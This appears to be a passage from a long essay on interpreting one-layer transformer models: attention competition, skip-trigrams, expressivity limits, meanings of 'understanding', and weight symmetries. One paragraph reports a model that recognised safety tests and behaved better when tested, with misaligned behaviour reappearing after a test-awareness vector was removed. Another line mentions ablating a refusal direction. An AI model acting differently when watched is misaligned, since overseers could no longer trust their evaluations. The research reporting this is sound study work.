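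Nanda also suggested that a head could detect what kind of text it is processing. Words like "return" and "yield" are much more common in Python code than in novels. A head could attend to them from any current token and raise the logits of all tokens common in code. Each link would look like an ordinary skip-trigram, but the head's effect would level off once a few such words were present.

### What training produces

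Constructing a model that can do something doesn't show that training would produce one. Shlegeris thought that gradient descent, the usual training method, would probably find his two-head solution easily, but he reported no experiment. For real text, he cited only an informal result from participants in REMIX, a research program run by Redwood Research. They had tried to measure how well bigrams and skip-trigrams approximate a trained one-layer model, and he described the fit as fair but far from excellent. This is weak evidence without published numbers, but it suggests that the approximation captures a good part of such a model and misses some of it.

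Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on a simplified version of indirect object identification. In the original task, a model has to complete a sentence like "When John and Mary …, John gave … to" with "Mary". In Adhikari's version, each sequence consists of a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, and a second marker, where the model must predict the name that occurred only once. With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and training used all of them.

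A model with one head assigned about 50% probability to each of the two names. A model with two heads reached 100% accuracy. One head attends about equally to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The other gives about half its attention to the repeated name, and its output points mostly along the difference between the right name and the wrong one. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name and strengthens the right one. Without position information, the same architecture reached only about 70% accuracy.

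This result is not a clean counterexample. Adhikari presents it as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument, on the grounds that a skip-gram model can't do the task, but skip-trigrams that depend on position can. For example, a name in the first or second slot can add 1 to its own logit, and a name in the third slot can subtract 1. After "John, Mary, Mary", John's logit is 1 and Mary's is 0. After "John, Mary, John", Mary's is 1 and John's is 0. Every other name has a logit of 0, so the correct name always has the highest logit.

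Of the first two names, the second head attends more to the one that isn't repeated. In a one-layer model, an attention score depends only on the two tokens involved and their positions. So for a given pair of names, the third name can change how much attention the first two receive in total, but not how they divide it. The pattern must come from competition for attention, which the task didn't require, with the third name receiving a different share in different sequences, averaged over many pairs of names.

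### "Keep in bay", revisited

Anthropic's researchers at first misread a case in which competition produced the whole result. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan described small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. These skip-trigrams all started with the same token but needed different outputs, like "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". A single head can't store both without also promoting "keep in bay".

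When there were more such skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan interpreted this as superposition, in which a network stores more things than it has separate room for, so they partly overlap. They warned that studying a single head in isolation could therefore be misleading.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained how a simpler model with two heads does it. In terms of "keep", the first head attends to the current token and acts as if "keep" had appeared, so it raises "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". The second head attends to "keep" if it is there, and then does nothing. If "keep" is missing, it attends to the current token instead and subtracts exactly what the first head added. With invented effects of 4, the outcome is:

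| Text so far | First head | Second head | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "keep … in" | +4 to "mind" | 0 | +4 to "mind" |
| "keep … at" | +4 to "bay" | 0 | +4 to "bay" |
| "… in", without "keep" | +4 to "mind" | −4 to "mind" | 0 |
| "… at", without "keep" | +4 to "bay" | −4 to "bay" | 0 |

Two heads can store many of these phrases without any errors, including the one that a single head can't avoid. Yet "keep" has no effect on the logits in either head's OV table, so the entry for "keep … in → mind" is zero, as with "Astrid" in Wong's example.

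Conerly, Jermyn and Olah were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. A commenter on a follow-up experiment by Greenspan and Wynroe speculated that the three had gone wrong because they kept thinking of the model as a set of skip-trigrams. On that view, the model had more skip-trigrams to store than heads to store them in, so superposition seemed the only explanation. But if the model makes a prediction and then cancels it unless the first token is present, there are only two jobs for the two heads. The three researchers' own correction supports this criticism, though they added that models trained on the task don't separate the two jobs this neatly, and that each head instead takes a subset of the skip-trigrams.

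Greenspan and Wynroe's own experiment found another use of competition. Their model had to read two "signal" tokens, each numbered from 1 to 4, and give a different answer for each pair. Its two heads learned nearly opposite priorities. The first attends to whichever signal comes earliest in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second does the same with the order 1, 4, 3, 2. If the signals are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so it promotes the answers for every pair containing 3 except 2 and 3. The second head attends to 4 and promotes the answers for every pair containing 4 except 1 and 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote.

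A single head could have solved this task without these priorities, by attending equally to both signals and letting each promote all the pairs that contain it. The two-head models still tended to learn the priorities, even when their heads were large enough for that solution. These are tiny models on artificial tasks, but they learned to use competition even where addition would have been enough.

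Overlap between heads may still exist as a separate phenomenon. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly trained a model to compress five artificial heads into two, and the five formed a regular geometric pattern like those seen in superposition among neurons. But the model was given its attention patterns and learned only how to mix them. It had no softmax to determine where to attend, so it could not have used the conditional trick, and the result doesn't show whether a language model would use that trick or overlap its heads.

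### What one layer cannot do

Someone who reads the tables entry by entry can miss much of what competition does, but competition doesn't make every kind of computation possible. One layer has trouble with any task in which the model must use the result of one lookup to decide where to look next.

The induction task from the 2021 paper is one of these. The model has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer model can do this only if the product of its number of heads, its width and the number of bits it keeps per number grows in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model can do it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and its bits per number only have to grow with the logarithm of the length.

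The proof uses the model to send a message from Alice to Bob. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them but can't tell her which, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. The proof interleaves Alice's bits with Bob's tokens, which are all zeros except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and adds another question mark at the end. A model that solves the induction task will output the bit Bob wants.

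In a one-layer model, each token's contribution to a head depends only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own tokens without knowing where Bob's question mark is. She sends him one averaged vector and one total weight for each head, and Bob adds the contributions of his tokens. If the model is always right, the few numbers Alice sends must contain all $k$ bits. The argument allows any function after the attention step, so it still holds if the model has an MLP layer of any size.

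*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies the same idea to combining two facts. A prompt might list the fathers of $n$ people and the birthdays of $n$ people, then ask for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. A single attention layer with $H$ heads of size $d$ and $p$ bits of precision can't always answer correctly once $n \log_2 n$ exceeds $H(d+1)p$.

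These theorems do little to limit small models on short texts. With 12 heads of size 64 and 32-bit numbers, $H(d+1)p$ is 24,960, so the limit of Peng and colleagues applies from about 2,250 people upward. With 10,000 people, it guarantees that the model answers wrongly at least 27% of the time on random questions. But listing even 2,250 facts twice would not fit into the 2,048 tokens that the 2021 models accept. The induction theorem doesn't rule out a model of this size either, because a text of 2,048 tokens has space for only about a thousand of Alice's bits. For short texts, the evidence comes from training. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer models on the induction task but could train two-layer ones.

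A one-layer transformer has similar trouble with nested brackets if its size doesn't grow with the text, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating such worst-case results to the behavior of trained models as still a central challenge for the field.

More precise numbers don't remove the barrier for combining facts. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) showed that even with unlimited precision, either the width or the MLP layer after attention has to grow as a power of the list's length. Precision does help with other tasks. A small one-layer model with unlimited precision can recognize palindromes of any length. With letters coded as 0 and 1, it computes a number proportional to the difference between the first and last letters, plus a tenth of the difference between the next pair,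 and so on, then checks whether the total is zero. An ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, so differences beyond roughly the seventh pair could be lost to rounding.

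## What could it mean to understand a model's weights?

Shlegeris agrees with Elhage and colleagues on the formula for a one-layer attention-only model, but disagrees with them about whether someone who has the formula, and every table that goes into it, understands the model. The answer depends on what "understand" means, and writers on neural networks and scientific theories use the word in at least six ways.

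Two imaginary tables help tell these apart. Each has a row and a column for every whole number from 1 to 31,623, which makes about a billion entries. In the product table, the entry for two numbers is their product. In the dice table, somebody chose each entry by rolling dice. A program that uses either table only looks up one entry and prints it.

### The role of each parameter

Shlegeris calls a parameter contextualized and understandable only if he can tell what role it plays without learning more about the other parameters or the data distribution (the inputs the model receives and how often each occurs). The attention scores in his four-string puzzle fail this test because nobody can tell what C's score does without knowing B's.

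Both billion-entry tables pass, regardless of their size. In each table, the entry for 212 and 305 alone determines the output for that pair. A person could therefore understand every parameter of the dice table and still be unable to say anything about the table as a whole.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton (2016) described a similar property called decomposability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warned against relying on this property too much, even for a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In his example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

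To put invented numbers on the example, suppose young unvaccinated people have a risk of 3%, old age adds 6 percentage points, and vaccination subtracts 2. Suppose also that 90% of vaccinated people are old, but only 10% of unvaccinated people are. The average risk is then 6.4% for the vaccinated and 3.6% for the unvaccinated. A regression that includes age gives vaccination a weight of −2, but leaving age out changes that weight to +2.8.

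Shlegeris's criterion can be read in two ways here. If a parameter's role is what it does to the output, both weights pass, since vaccination always adds −2 in one model and +2.8 in the other. If the role includes why the parameter has its value, the +2.8 fails, because it comes from a correlation in the data. Shlegeris seems to want the reason too, since he complained that one couldn't see why an attention score had its value without looking at the others. But then almost any model trained on correlated inputs would fail, including most regressions. His objection applies better to attention scores, because they fail even on the first reading.

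### No algorithmic mystery

In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues briefly discussed whether they "fully understand" one-layer models and answered that it depends on what one means. They claimed to understand the model as one might understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database when one knows what it means to query it. They wrote that in this sense there is no longer any "algorithmic mystery".

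A reader who understands a model in this way knows both the procedure and what the numbers refer to. Knowing the procedure is not enough, because anyone can look it up for a network of any depth. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes this point about networks that recognize images. Researchers have all the weights and elementary operations of such a network and can compute anything they like about its internal state, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. If a complete description were enough, we would already understand GPT-3 too. For one-layer models, path expansion added labels for what the numbers refer to.

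The dice table passes this test as easily as the product table, because we can know exactly how to query a database even if its contents are arbitrary.

The comparison with a database makes a one-layer model sound simpler than it is, because a simple query only returns a record. Elhage and colleagues wrote that a single attention layer is "mostly" a generalized linear model, meaning a regression whose total passes through a fixed function. That description leaves out the competition for attention.

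### Holding the model in mind

A stricter demand, which Lipton calls simulatability, is that a person can contemplate the whole model at once. He suggests that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Simulatability could depend on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction, and the two can be very different. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows only one path through them.

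A person can quickly look up any entry in a well-organized table of a billion entries, even though nobody could memorize them all. Using a one-layer model's expanded tables is harder because each logit combines many entries. For the three-token text "keep it in" and a model with twelve heads, ignoring position, a person needs 36 attention scores. Each logit is then a weighted sum of 37 entries, 36 from the OV tables and one from the bigram table. Comparing the logits for "mind" and "bay" takes 74 entries, which is manageable with a calculator. Finding the probability of "mind" requires all 50,000 logits, or 1.85 million entries, which would take three weeks at one entry per second without a break. For a text of 2,048 tokens, it would take 39 years.

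Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human limits narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself. A regression with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, can be less transparent than a small neural network. So for Lipton, one can fail to understand the giant regression that Elhage and colleagues chose as their standard of understanding. They would probably have agreed, since they wrote in the same passage that the model is far too big to hold in one's head without further work on summarizing it.

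Lipton's vocabulary is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that any simulatable model is also decomposable. In the survey, a model is simulatable only if a person can reason about it as a whole. If doing the model's arithmetic were enough, the claim would be false, because a person can work through a network of three neurons on paper without knowing what each neuron stands for.

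### A much shorter description

In *Understanding as Compression*, Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) describes a fellow student who memorized an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician could rebuild the proof from the rules of the system and a rough plan, without memorizing it. On Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation.

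By this definition, the two tables of a billion entries each are very different, because a rule of a few lines generates every entry of the product table, while the dice table has no description much shorter than itself. Wilkenfeld also uses multiplication as an example. He knows the table up to 12 by heart, but he still understands multiplication because he can also produce the entries by repeated addition. His daughter, who is still learning, can only use repeated addition, and he thinks it is right to say that she understands single-digit multiplication.

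But a short description isn't enough by itself. The twelve-head model's weights are a description of its expanded tables that is nearly 800 times shorter than the tables, but nobody could read the weights. Lillicrap and Kording similarly report that researchers have compressed image-recognition networks to about 100,000 parameters without making them any easier to understand. Wilkenfeld deals with such cases by counting only compression that a person could use.

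Lillicrap and Kording think that people have so far meaningfully understood only things that have a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go, and a player who learned any small number of rules would still gain a lot from learning the rest. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks trained on complicated tasks to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that no rule predicts. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

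One-layer language models also store facts, such as which surname follows "Barack". A sentence or two can describe the copying heads, but there is a limit to how much a list of names can be shortened. How well a model compresses is therefore a matter of degree. One way to measure this is by the length of a proof that the model reaches a certain accuracy.

Lillicrap and Kording propose a different short description, the code that defines and trains the network. It can take fewer than 100 lines, and they argue that it is more useful than the weights for changing the network or building a new one. But producing the weights also requires the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an explanation of vision would then have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even with the code and the data, a reader would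 have to train the model and examine it to find out about "keep it in bay".

A short description can also be wrong about details. If the product table listed 17 × 23 as 392 instead of 391, the rule would still describe multiplication correctly but would no longer match the table. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which 22 data points roughly follow a simple curve. He concedes that a complicated curve fitted closely to all 22 points would give a better understanding of those points alone, although the simple curve is better for understanding how they fit into the wider world. Understanding a particular set of weights is like understanding those points alone, because the model's mistakes are part of what has to be explained. "This head completes common phrases" is therefore too short a description if the head also promotes mistakes such as "keep it in bay".

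In *Muddy understanding* (2017), Wilkenfeld uses separate scales for how accurate a person's understanding is and what they can do with it. The multiplication rule would score higher than the faulty table on ability and slightly lower on accuracy.

### Predicting what the model will do

Understanding can also be defined as an ability. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers of science de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed a general criterion for when a theory is intelligible, and argued that which theories meet it depends on context and can change over time. De Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, gives a version for the quantitative physical sciences, in which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without exact calculation.

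The last condition is important for neural networks because anyone can predict exactly what a model will do by running it. Prediction shows understanding only if the person takes a shortcut. Someone who knows the rule for multiplying can tell that 20,011 × 30,007 is about 600 million and ends in 7. They can also multiply 40,000 by 40,000, which isn't in the product table. The dice table allows no shortcuts and gives no way to work out results for larger numbers.

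Predicting the effect of a change is a different skill, and the dice table makes it easy because altering one entry changes only one output.

In a one-layer model, the effects of a change can spread further. Suppose we lower B's score in the first head of the two-head solution to the four-string puzzle from 10 to 0. B has no direct effect on any logit in that head, but the head now attends to C or D even when the first letter is B. It then adds as much to the wrong answer as the second head adds to the right one, so T and F tie on both strings that start with B. The two strings that start with A are unaffected. A reader can work this out from the tables, but only by looking at both heads.

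Interpretability researchers often test explanations by checking their predictions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, recommends making predictions that are falsifiable. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. The same post suggests handcrafting inputs that should fool the model if the explanation is right. The 2021 paper's explanation has a small success by this standard, because a reader can use the tables to predict phrase bugs such as "keep it in bay".

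This definition doesn't require reading any weights, though. Someone who has watched a model for long enough might predict its behavior well and have no idea how it works. A reviewer of de Regt's book raised a similar worry about its account of explanation, which requires an intelligible theory, agreement with the evidence and consistency. The reviewer thought a story made up after the fact could meet all these conditions.

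### Enough for a purpose

The DeepMind team goes further and judges understanding by whether it helps with a particular task. Nanda, who now leads the team, explained its change of direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and was disappointed by the progress, including its own. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

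The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic's usual safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, researchers found a vector in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behavior reappeared in about 8% of cases. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to partly repair the test.

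By this standard, we can't say whether someone understands the product table or the dice table until they name a purpose. If the purpose is to check that no entry exceeds some limit, a computer can scan either table without using the rule for multiplying. Extending the product table, however, requires that rule.

Few people have a practical use for a one-layer language model, so the most likely purpose of understanding one is to learn something that helps with larger models. Elhage and colleagues had this aim, and they used the same algebra to find induction heads in two-layer models. They did not need a summary of the billions of entries in the one-layer tables to do this.

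Other researchers still want full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working. It compares them to someone who fixes broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs. The post concedes that "full understanding" has no fully rigorous definition, but proposes ways to measure progress, such as checking whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. According to the post, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests its author can think of.

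A commenter on the post objected that if full understanding means a person can answer any question about a system, it is impossible, because no human can hold all the detail in their head. The commenter argued that giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't help, because they would also have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes their answer wrong.

This objection is much weaker for a single attention layer. For any given text, the formula shows exactly which table entries matter, so a reader can ignore the rest. The objection does apply to questions about every possible text, such as whether anything could make "bay" the most likely word after "keep it in". Another commenter proposed going back to one-layer models and fully understanding them before moving on to two layers, which would be pointless if the 2021 paper had already explained one-layer models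 completely.

### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Elhage and colleagues called the one-layer model a "compressed Chinese room". Searle asked whether the man in the room understands Chinese, while the question here is whether someone who opens the room and reads the cards understands the room. With the original weights, this person is no better off than Searle's man, because the numbers have no labels that the person recognizes. Expanding the weights amounts to translating the cards. The person can then read each card and knows the procedure for using them, but still has billions of cards and no summary.

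The translated cards still don't meet Shlegeris's criterion. A reader can fully understand the procedure yet be unable to say what role a single score plays, because tokens compete for attention.

The two sides' positions on each meaning of "understand" look like this:

| Meaning | Elhage and colleagues | Shlegeris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each parameter's role is clear by itself | Called all parameters "contextualized and understandable", but noted that attention depends on the whole context | Requires this, and shows that attention scores fail |
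| No algorithmic mystery remains | Claimed this | Doesn't dispute the formula |
| A person can hold the model in mind | Denied this | Doesn't discuss it |
| There is a much shorter description | Hoped for one | Doesn't discuss it |
| A person can predict the model | Gave examples, such as the phrase bugs | Shows that adding up skip-trigrams can give no answer |
| A person knows enough for a purpose | Wanted patterns that carry over to larger models | Saw no persuasive evidence either way on whether the skip-trigram approximation is useful |

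Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Elhage and colleagues had already said that nobody could hold the model in mind and that they lacked a good way to summarize it, so neither point is an argument against them. Shlegeris can accept everything they said about databases and regressions without giving up his criterion. Most of the disagreement came from the phrase "contextualized and understandable", which Shlegeris took to mean that a person can tell what each number is for without looking at the others.

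The disagreement about prediction is partly empirical. The full formula takes a lot of work to use, and a shortcut means relying on a few large entries and assuming that the rest of the text doesn't change the result. How often this works depends on the trained model and the texts it receives, so the definitions and the four-string proof can't settle it.

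## Can weights be read one at a time, and without the data?

Relying on a few large entries is reasonable only if each entry means much the same thing in every text. Algebra alone shows that this is false for some of a transformer's numbers.

### Changes that make no difference

Adding the same constant to all the attention scores at one position has no effect. If "in" gave scores of 13, 10 and 10 to "keep", "it" and "in" instead of 3, 0 and 0, "keep" would still get 0.91 of the attention. The constant $c$ multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels:

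$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{s_j}}{e^c\sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Attention therefore depends only on differences between scores, which *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem. A score of 3 for "keep" doesn't determine how much attention "keep" gets, because that also depends on the other tokens' scores. But if "keep" scores 3 more than "it", then "keep" gets about 20 times as much attention as "it" in every text that contains both, if position doesn't matter. Likewise, in the first head of the four-string puzzle, adding B changes the total attention left for C and Q, but C still gets 148 times as much as Q.

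The same cancellation applies to the logits. A head that adds 4 to the logit of "mind" makes "mind" more likely only if it adds less than 4 to the logits of some other tokens.

Some learned parameters have no effect on a transformer's output. Many transformers add a constant vector, the key bias, to every key. Its dot product with a given query is the same for every key, so it shifts all of that query's scores equally, and softmax gives the same attention weights after such a shift. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) concludes that the key bias is redundant. Interpreting its entries would therefore not help explain what the model does.

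The entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do matter, but only through the product of the two matrices. For any invertible matrix $M$, one can replace $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^{\top}W_K$, and the two changes cancel in every score:

$$(MW_Q x_i)\cdot\bigl((M^{-1})^{\top}W_K x_j\bigr) = x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}M^{\top}(M^{-1})^{\top}W_K x_j = (W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j) .$$

For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (1, 1) have a dot product of 3. With

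$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (1, 0), and their dot product is still 3. Opposite changes to $W_V$ and $W_O$ cancel in the same way.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculated the size of this freedom. A model with one full-width head could lose half of its query and key parameters without losing any possible behaviour. With $H$ heads that split the width between them, the fraction is $1/(2H)$, which is 1/24, or about 4%, for the twelve-head models of 2021. Each of their heads has 98,304 query and key weights, of which 4,096 are surplus. The freedom is spread over all of these weights, so the other 96% don't have a fixed meaning. For example, multiplying one row of $W_Q$ by 1,000 and dividing the matching row of $W_K$ by 1,000 changes 1,536 weights and no predictions.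 Rotary position encoding, which many newer models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. By Morrow's analysis, this removes most of the freedom but not all.

The products are much better defined. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proved that two attention layers of the same shape compute the same function only if they differ by such cancelling changes and by the order of their heads. The theorem requires each product to have the highest rank its head size allows, and no two heads to have the same QK product. Randomly initialized weights generally meet both conditions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that if two heads did have the same QK product, one could divide their combined effect between them in any way. For example, a combined OV entry of 4 could be 10 in one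 head and −6 in the other.

None of this is a problem for Elhage and colleagues' method, which uses the products of the weight matrices. It does mean that each row of a QK table needs a baseline. If a model puts the same special token at the start of every text, that token is a natural choice because it always competes for attention. Without such a token, a reader could compare each score with the row's average, but would have to choose between counting every token equally and counting each by how often it occurs, and the weights don't contain those frequencies.

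Tran and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the two layers agree on every possible input vector. If the layers only have to agree on the texts of one task, their weights can differ far more.

### Many ways to match brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied how large those differences can be. Myopic methods examine one component at a time, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix. The task was to continue strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model needs to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The obvious solution is for a head to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had seen trained transformers do so.

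Wen and colleagues proved that a much weaker condition is enough. They studied two-layer transformers in which the second layer receives only the type and nesting depth of each bracket from the first. To predict perfectly on strings of any length, the second layer must satisfy what they call the balance condition: the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel.

Inserting copies of "()" into a string doesn't change the right continuation. If each pair made even a small net contribution, enough pairs would outweigh everything else, because layer normalization rescales the total to a fixed size. The model could then no longer identify which earlier bracket was still open. For a pair's contributions to cancel, the difference between the attention scores of the opening bracket and its partner must be the same from every closing bracket that attends to them. Their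 value vectors can then compensate for any unequal attention to the two.

This condition concerns a relation between scores, and many attention patterns satisfy it. One is uniform attention, which weights every earlier token equally. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed this way, and the models reached over 99% accuracy. You can't tell from the attention pattern that the task involves brackets, because the MLP layer completes the computation that finds the last open bracket.

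Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy. The researchers compared second-layer attention patterns across models from 40 random starting points, using the same string of 16 brackets. The average squared difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to give only bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. The variety therefore depends heavily on how much the rest of the model is constrained.

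The balance condition doesn't carry over to one layer as it stands, since the proof needs a first layer that has already worked out the nesting depth. Wen and colleagues extend their results to wider and deeper models, not to shallower ones. But the same kind of freedom exists in one layer on an easier task. Suppose there is only one type of bracket, and a head has to give a positive output when some bracket is still open and zero otherwise. Here are two invented heads that both do this:

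| | Even head | Uneven head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to "(" compared with ")" | equal | twice as much |
| Effect of full attention to "(" | +1 | +0.5 |
| Effect of full attention to ")" | −1 | −1 |
| Output after "()" | 0 | 0 |
| Output after "(()" | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The uneven head attends more to opening brackets, but the OV table shows that it gives them half the effect, so reading attention alone can mislead.

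One experiment did use a one-layer model. Wen and colleagues trained it to output each bracket it received, and it was over 90% accurate. Its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. This seemingly meaningful pattern doesn't explain how the model does the task, because the current bracket can bypass the head through the residual stream. A reader who expanded the model would find that path as a separate term.

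Wen and colleagues also proved that if a transformer with random weights is wider than a target transformer and has four times as many layers, then with high probability one can make it approximate the target just by setting some of its weights to zero. It follows that for any single matrix in the random network, there are two ways of zeroing weights that result in the same matrix but make the network approximate different targets. One therefore can't tell from that matrix alone which of the two functions the network computes.

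The theorem covers a one-layer target, but the random network would then have four layers. For a one-layer network, the conclusion is easy to reach without the theorem. Two models can have identical QK circuits and completely different OV circuits. Both might attend to "keep", for example, while one promotes "mind" and the other promotes "Paris". This is a good reason not to interpret a matrix by itself, but it isn't an objection to multiplying together all the matrices along a path. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict circuit-level work, and they list the 2021 paper as an example of it.

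### A head that switches itself off

Shlegeris's objection applies to the multiplied tables too. He argued that even if a particular one-layer model represents only bigrams and skip-trigrams, one can't read them from the weights without knowing the data distribution.

He gave the example of a head that attends to nouns in news articles and promotes related nouns. Its associations would be unhelpful in a Python file, even where the same words appear. The head could avoid promoting those nouns by attending strongly to any Python keywords present and writing nothing when it does.

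Suppose "budget" has a score of 4, and full attention to it adds 3 to the logit of "deficit". The keyword "yield" has a score of 9 and no effect on the logits. The exponentiated scores of all the other tokens add up to 10.

| Text | Attention to "budget" | Added to "deficit" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News article, without "yield" | 54.6 / 64.6 = 0.85 | 2.5 |
| Python file, with "yield" | 54.6 / 8,167.7 = 0.007 | 0.02 |

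Someone who looked up only "budget" would find the same two entries in both cases and miss that the head is off in the Python file. Shlegeris said he wasn't comfortable ruling out such a head without evidence. He didn't claim that anyone had found one, or that it is the best way for a model to solve the problem.

The example combines two difficulties. The first is competition for attention, which a patient reader can resolve from the weights alone. The row of scores contains the 9 for "yield", and the OV table shows that "yield" has no effect, so the reader can work out that "yield" suppresses "budget". The second is that the weights don't connect "yield" with Python or show that "yield" and "budget" rarely appear together. The reader has to know something about Python files to describe the head as "off in Python files".

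Shlegeris thought this was the main lesson of the exchange. He believed that models' internals are closely tied to facts about the data, and that interpretability researchers should accept this and plan accordingly. He was sceptical of any attempt to understand models without reference to their inputs.

### Explanations that break

Olah agreed that researchers should use the data. He wrote that someone reverse-engineering an ordinary computer program would want records of it running, and that the same is true of a neural network. But he ultimately wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those they were trained on. An explanation that holds only on a narrow set of inputs is little help with that, and he was much more worried about such explanations than about global ones with gaps.

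The word "yield" shows how an explanation of this kind could fail, because it is a Python keyword that is also common in articles about government bonds. Someone who had watched the invented head on ordinary news and on code would conclude that it works in news and switches off in Python. They would then expect it to promote "deficit" in an article about the budget and the yield on government debt, but the tables correctly predict that it will do almost nothing there.

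In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking at their behavior only on arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns and the beginnings of an explanation. The explanation failed when he went back to the full range of training text. The components he had thought were for arithmetic also did other things, often as their main function.

This anecdote comes from what he called a very casual investigation, with no published details, so we can't tell from it how often such explanations fail. It does show that they can fail when a component has several functions and a narrow set of inputs reveals only one of them.

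Another participant replied that the 2021 paper does something similar when it describes induction heads, since those heads also do things other than induction. Olah thought that most of them are still primarily induction heads. He based this on an informal look at their behavior on many random training examples, which is also evidence from a distribution, though a very broad one. He had already said that he could reluctantly accept explanations built on the entire training distribution, given a strong theoretical argument that they would generalize.

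### Binding the tables to a distribution

Olah suggested combining the two approaches by "binding" a global account to a distribution, which gives an account of what happens on that distribution. In his comparison with proteins, the table of binding strengths is the global account. If we also know that only certain chemicals ever occur together, we can use the table to write a short summary of which will block which.

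For the invented head, the global account is its two tables and the softmax. Binding it to news and Python adds the facts that ordinary news has "budget" but rarely "yield", while Python files often have "yield". This gives the short description "promotes related nouns in news, off in Python". Binding the same tables to financial journalism would give a different description. One can't recover the tables from the short description, because many different tables would produce the same behavior on news and Python.

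Binding also makes the word "bug" precise. The tables for "keep … in bay" and "keep … in mind" look alike, and an impartial account of the mechanism would include both. Elhage and colleagues could call the first a bug only because they knew which phrases people write. Olah thought that analysing a model on its training distribution might automate this judgement, and Turner, Wu and Batson later measured harmful weights in their 2026 model. An explanation could then leave out the bugs that the bigram table or other heads correct in practice, which would make it simpler but less reliable on unusual text.

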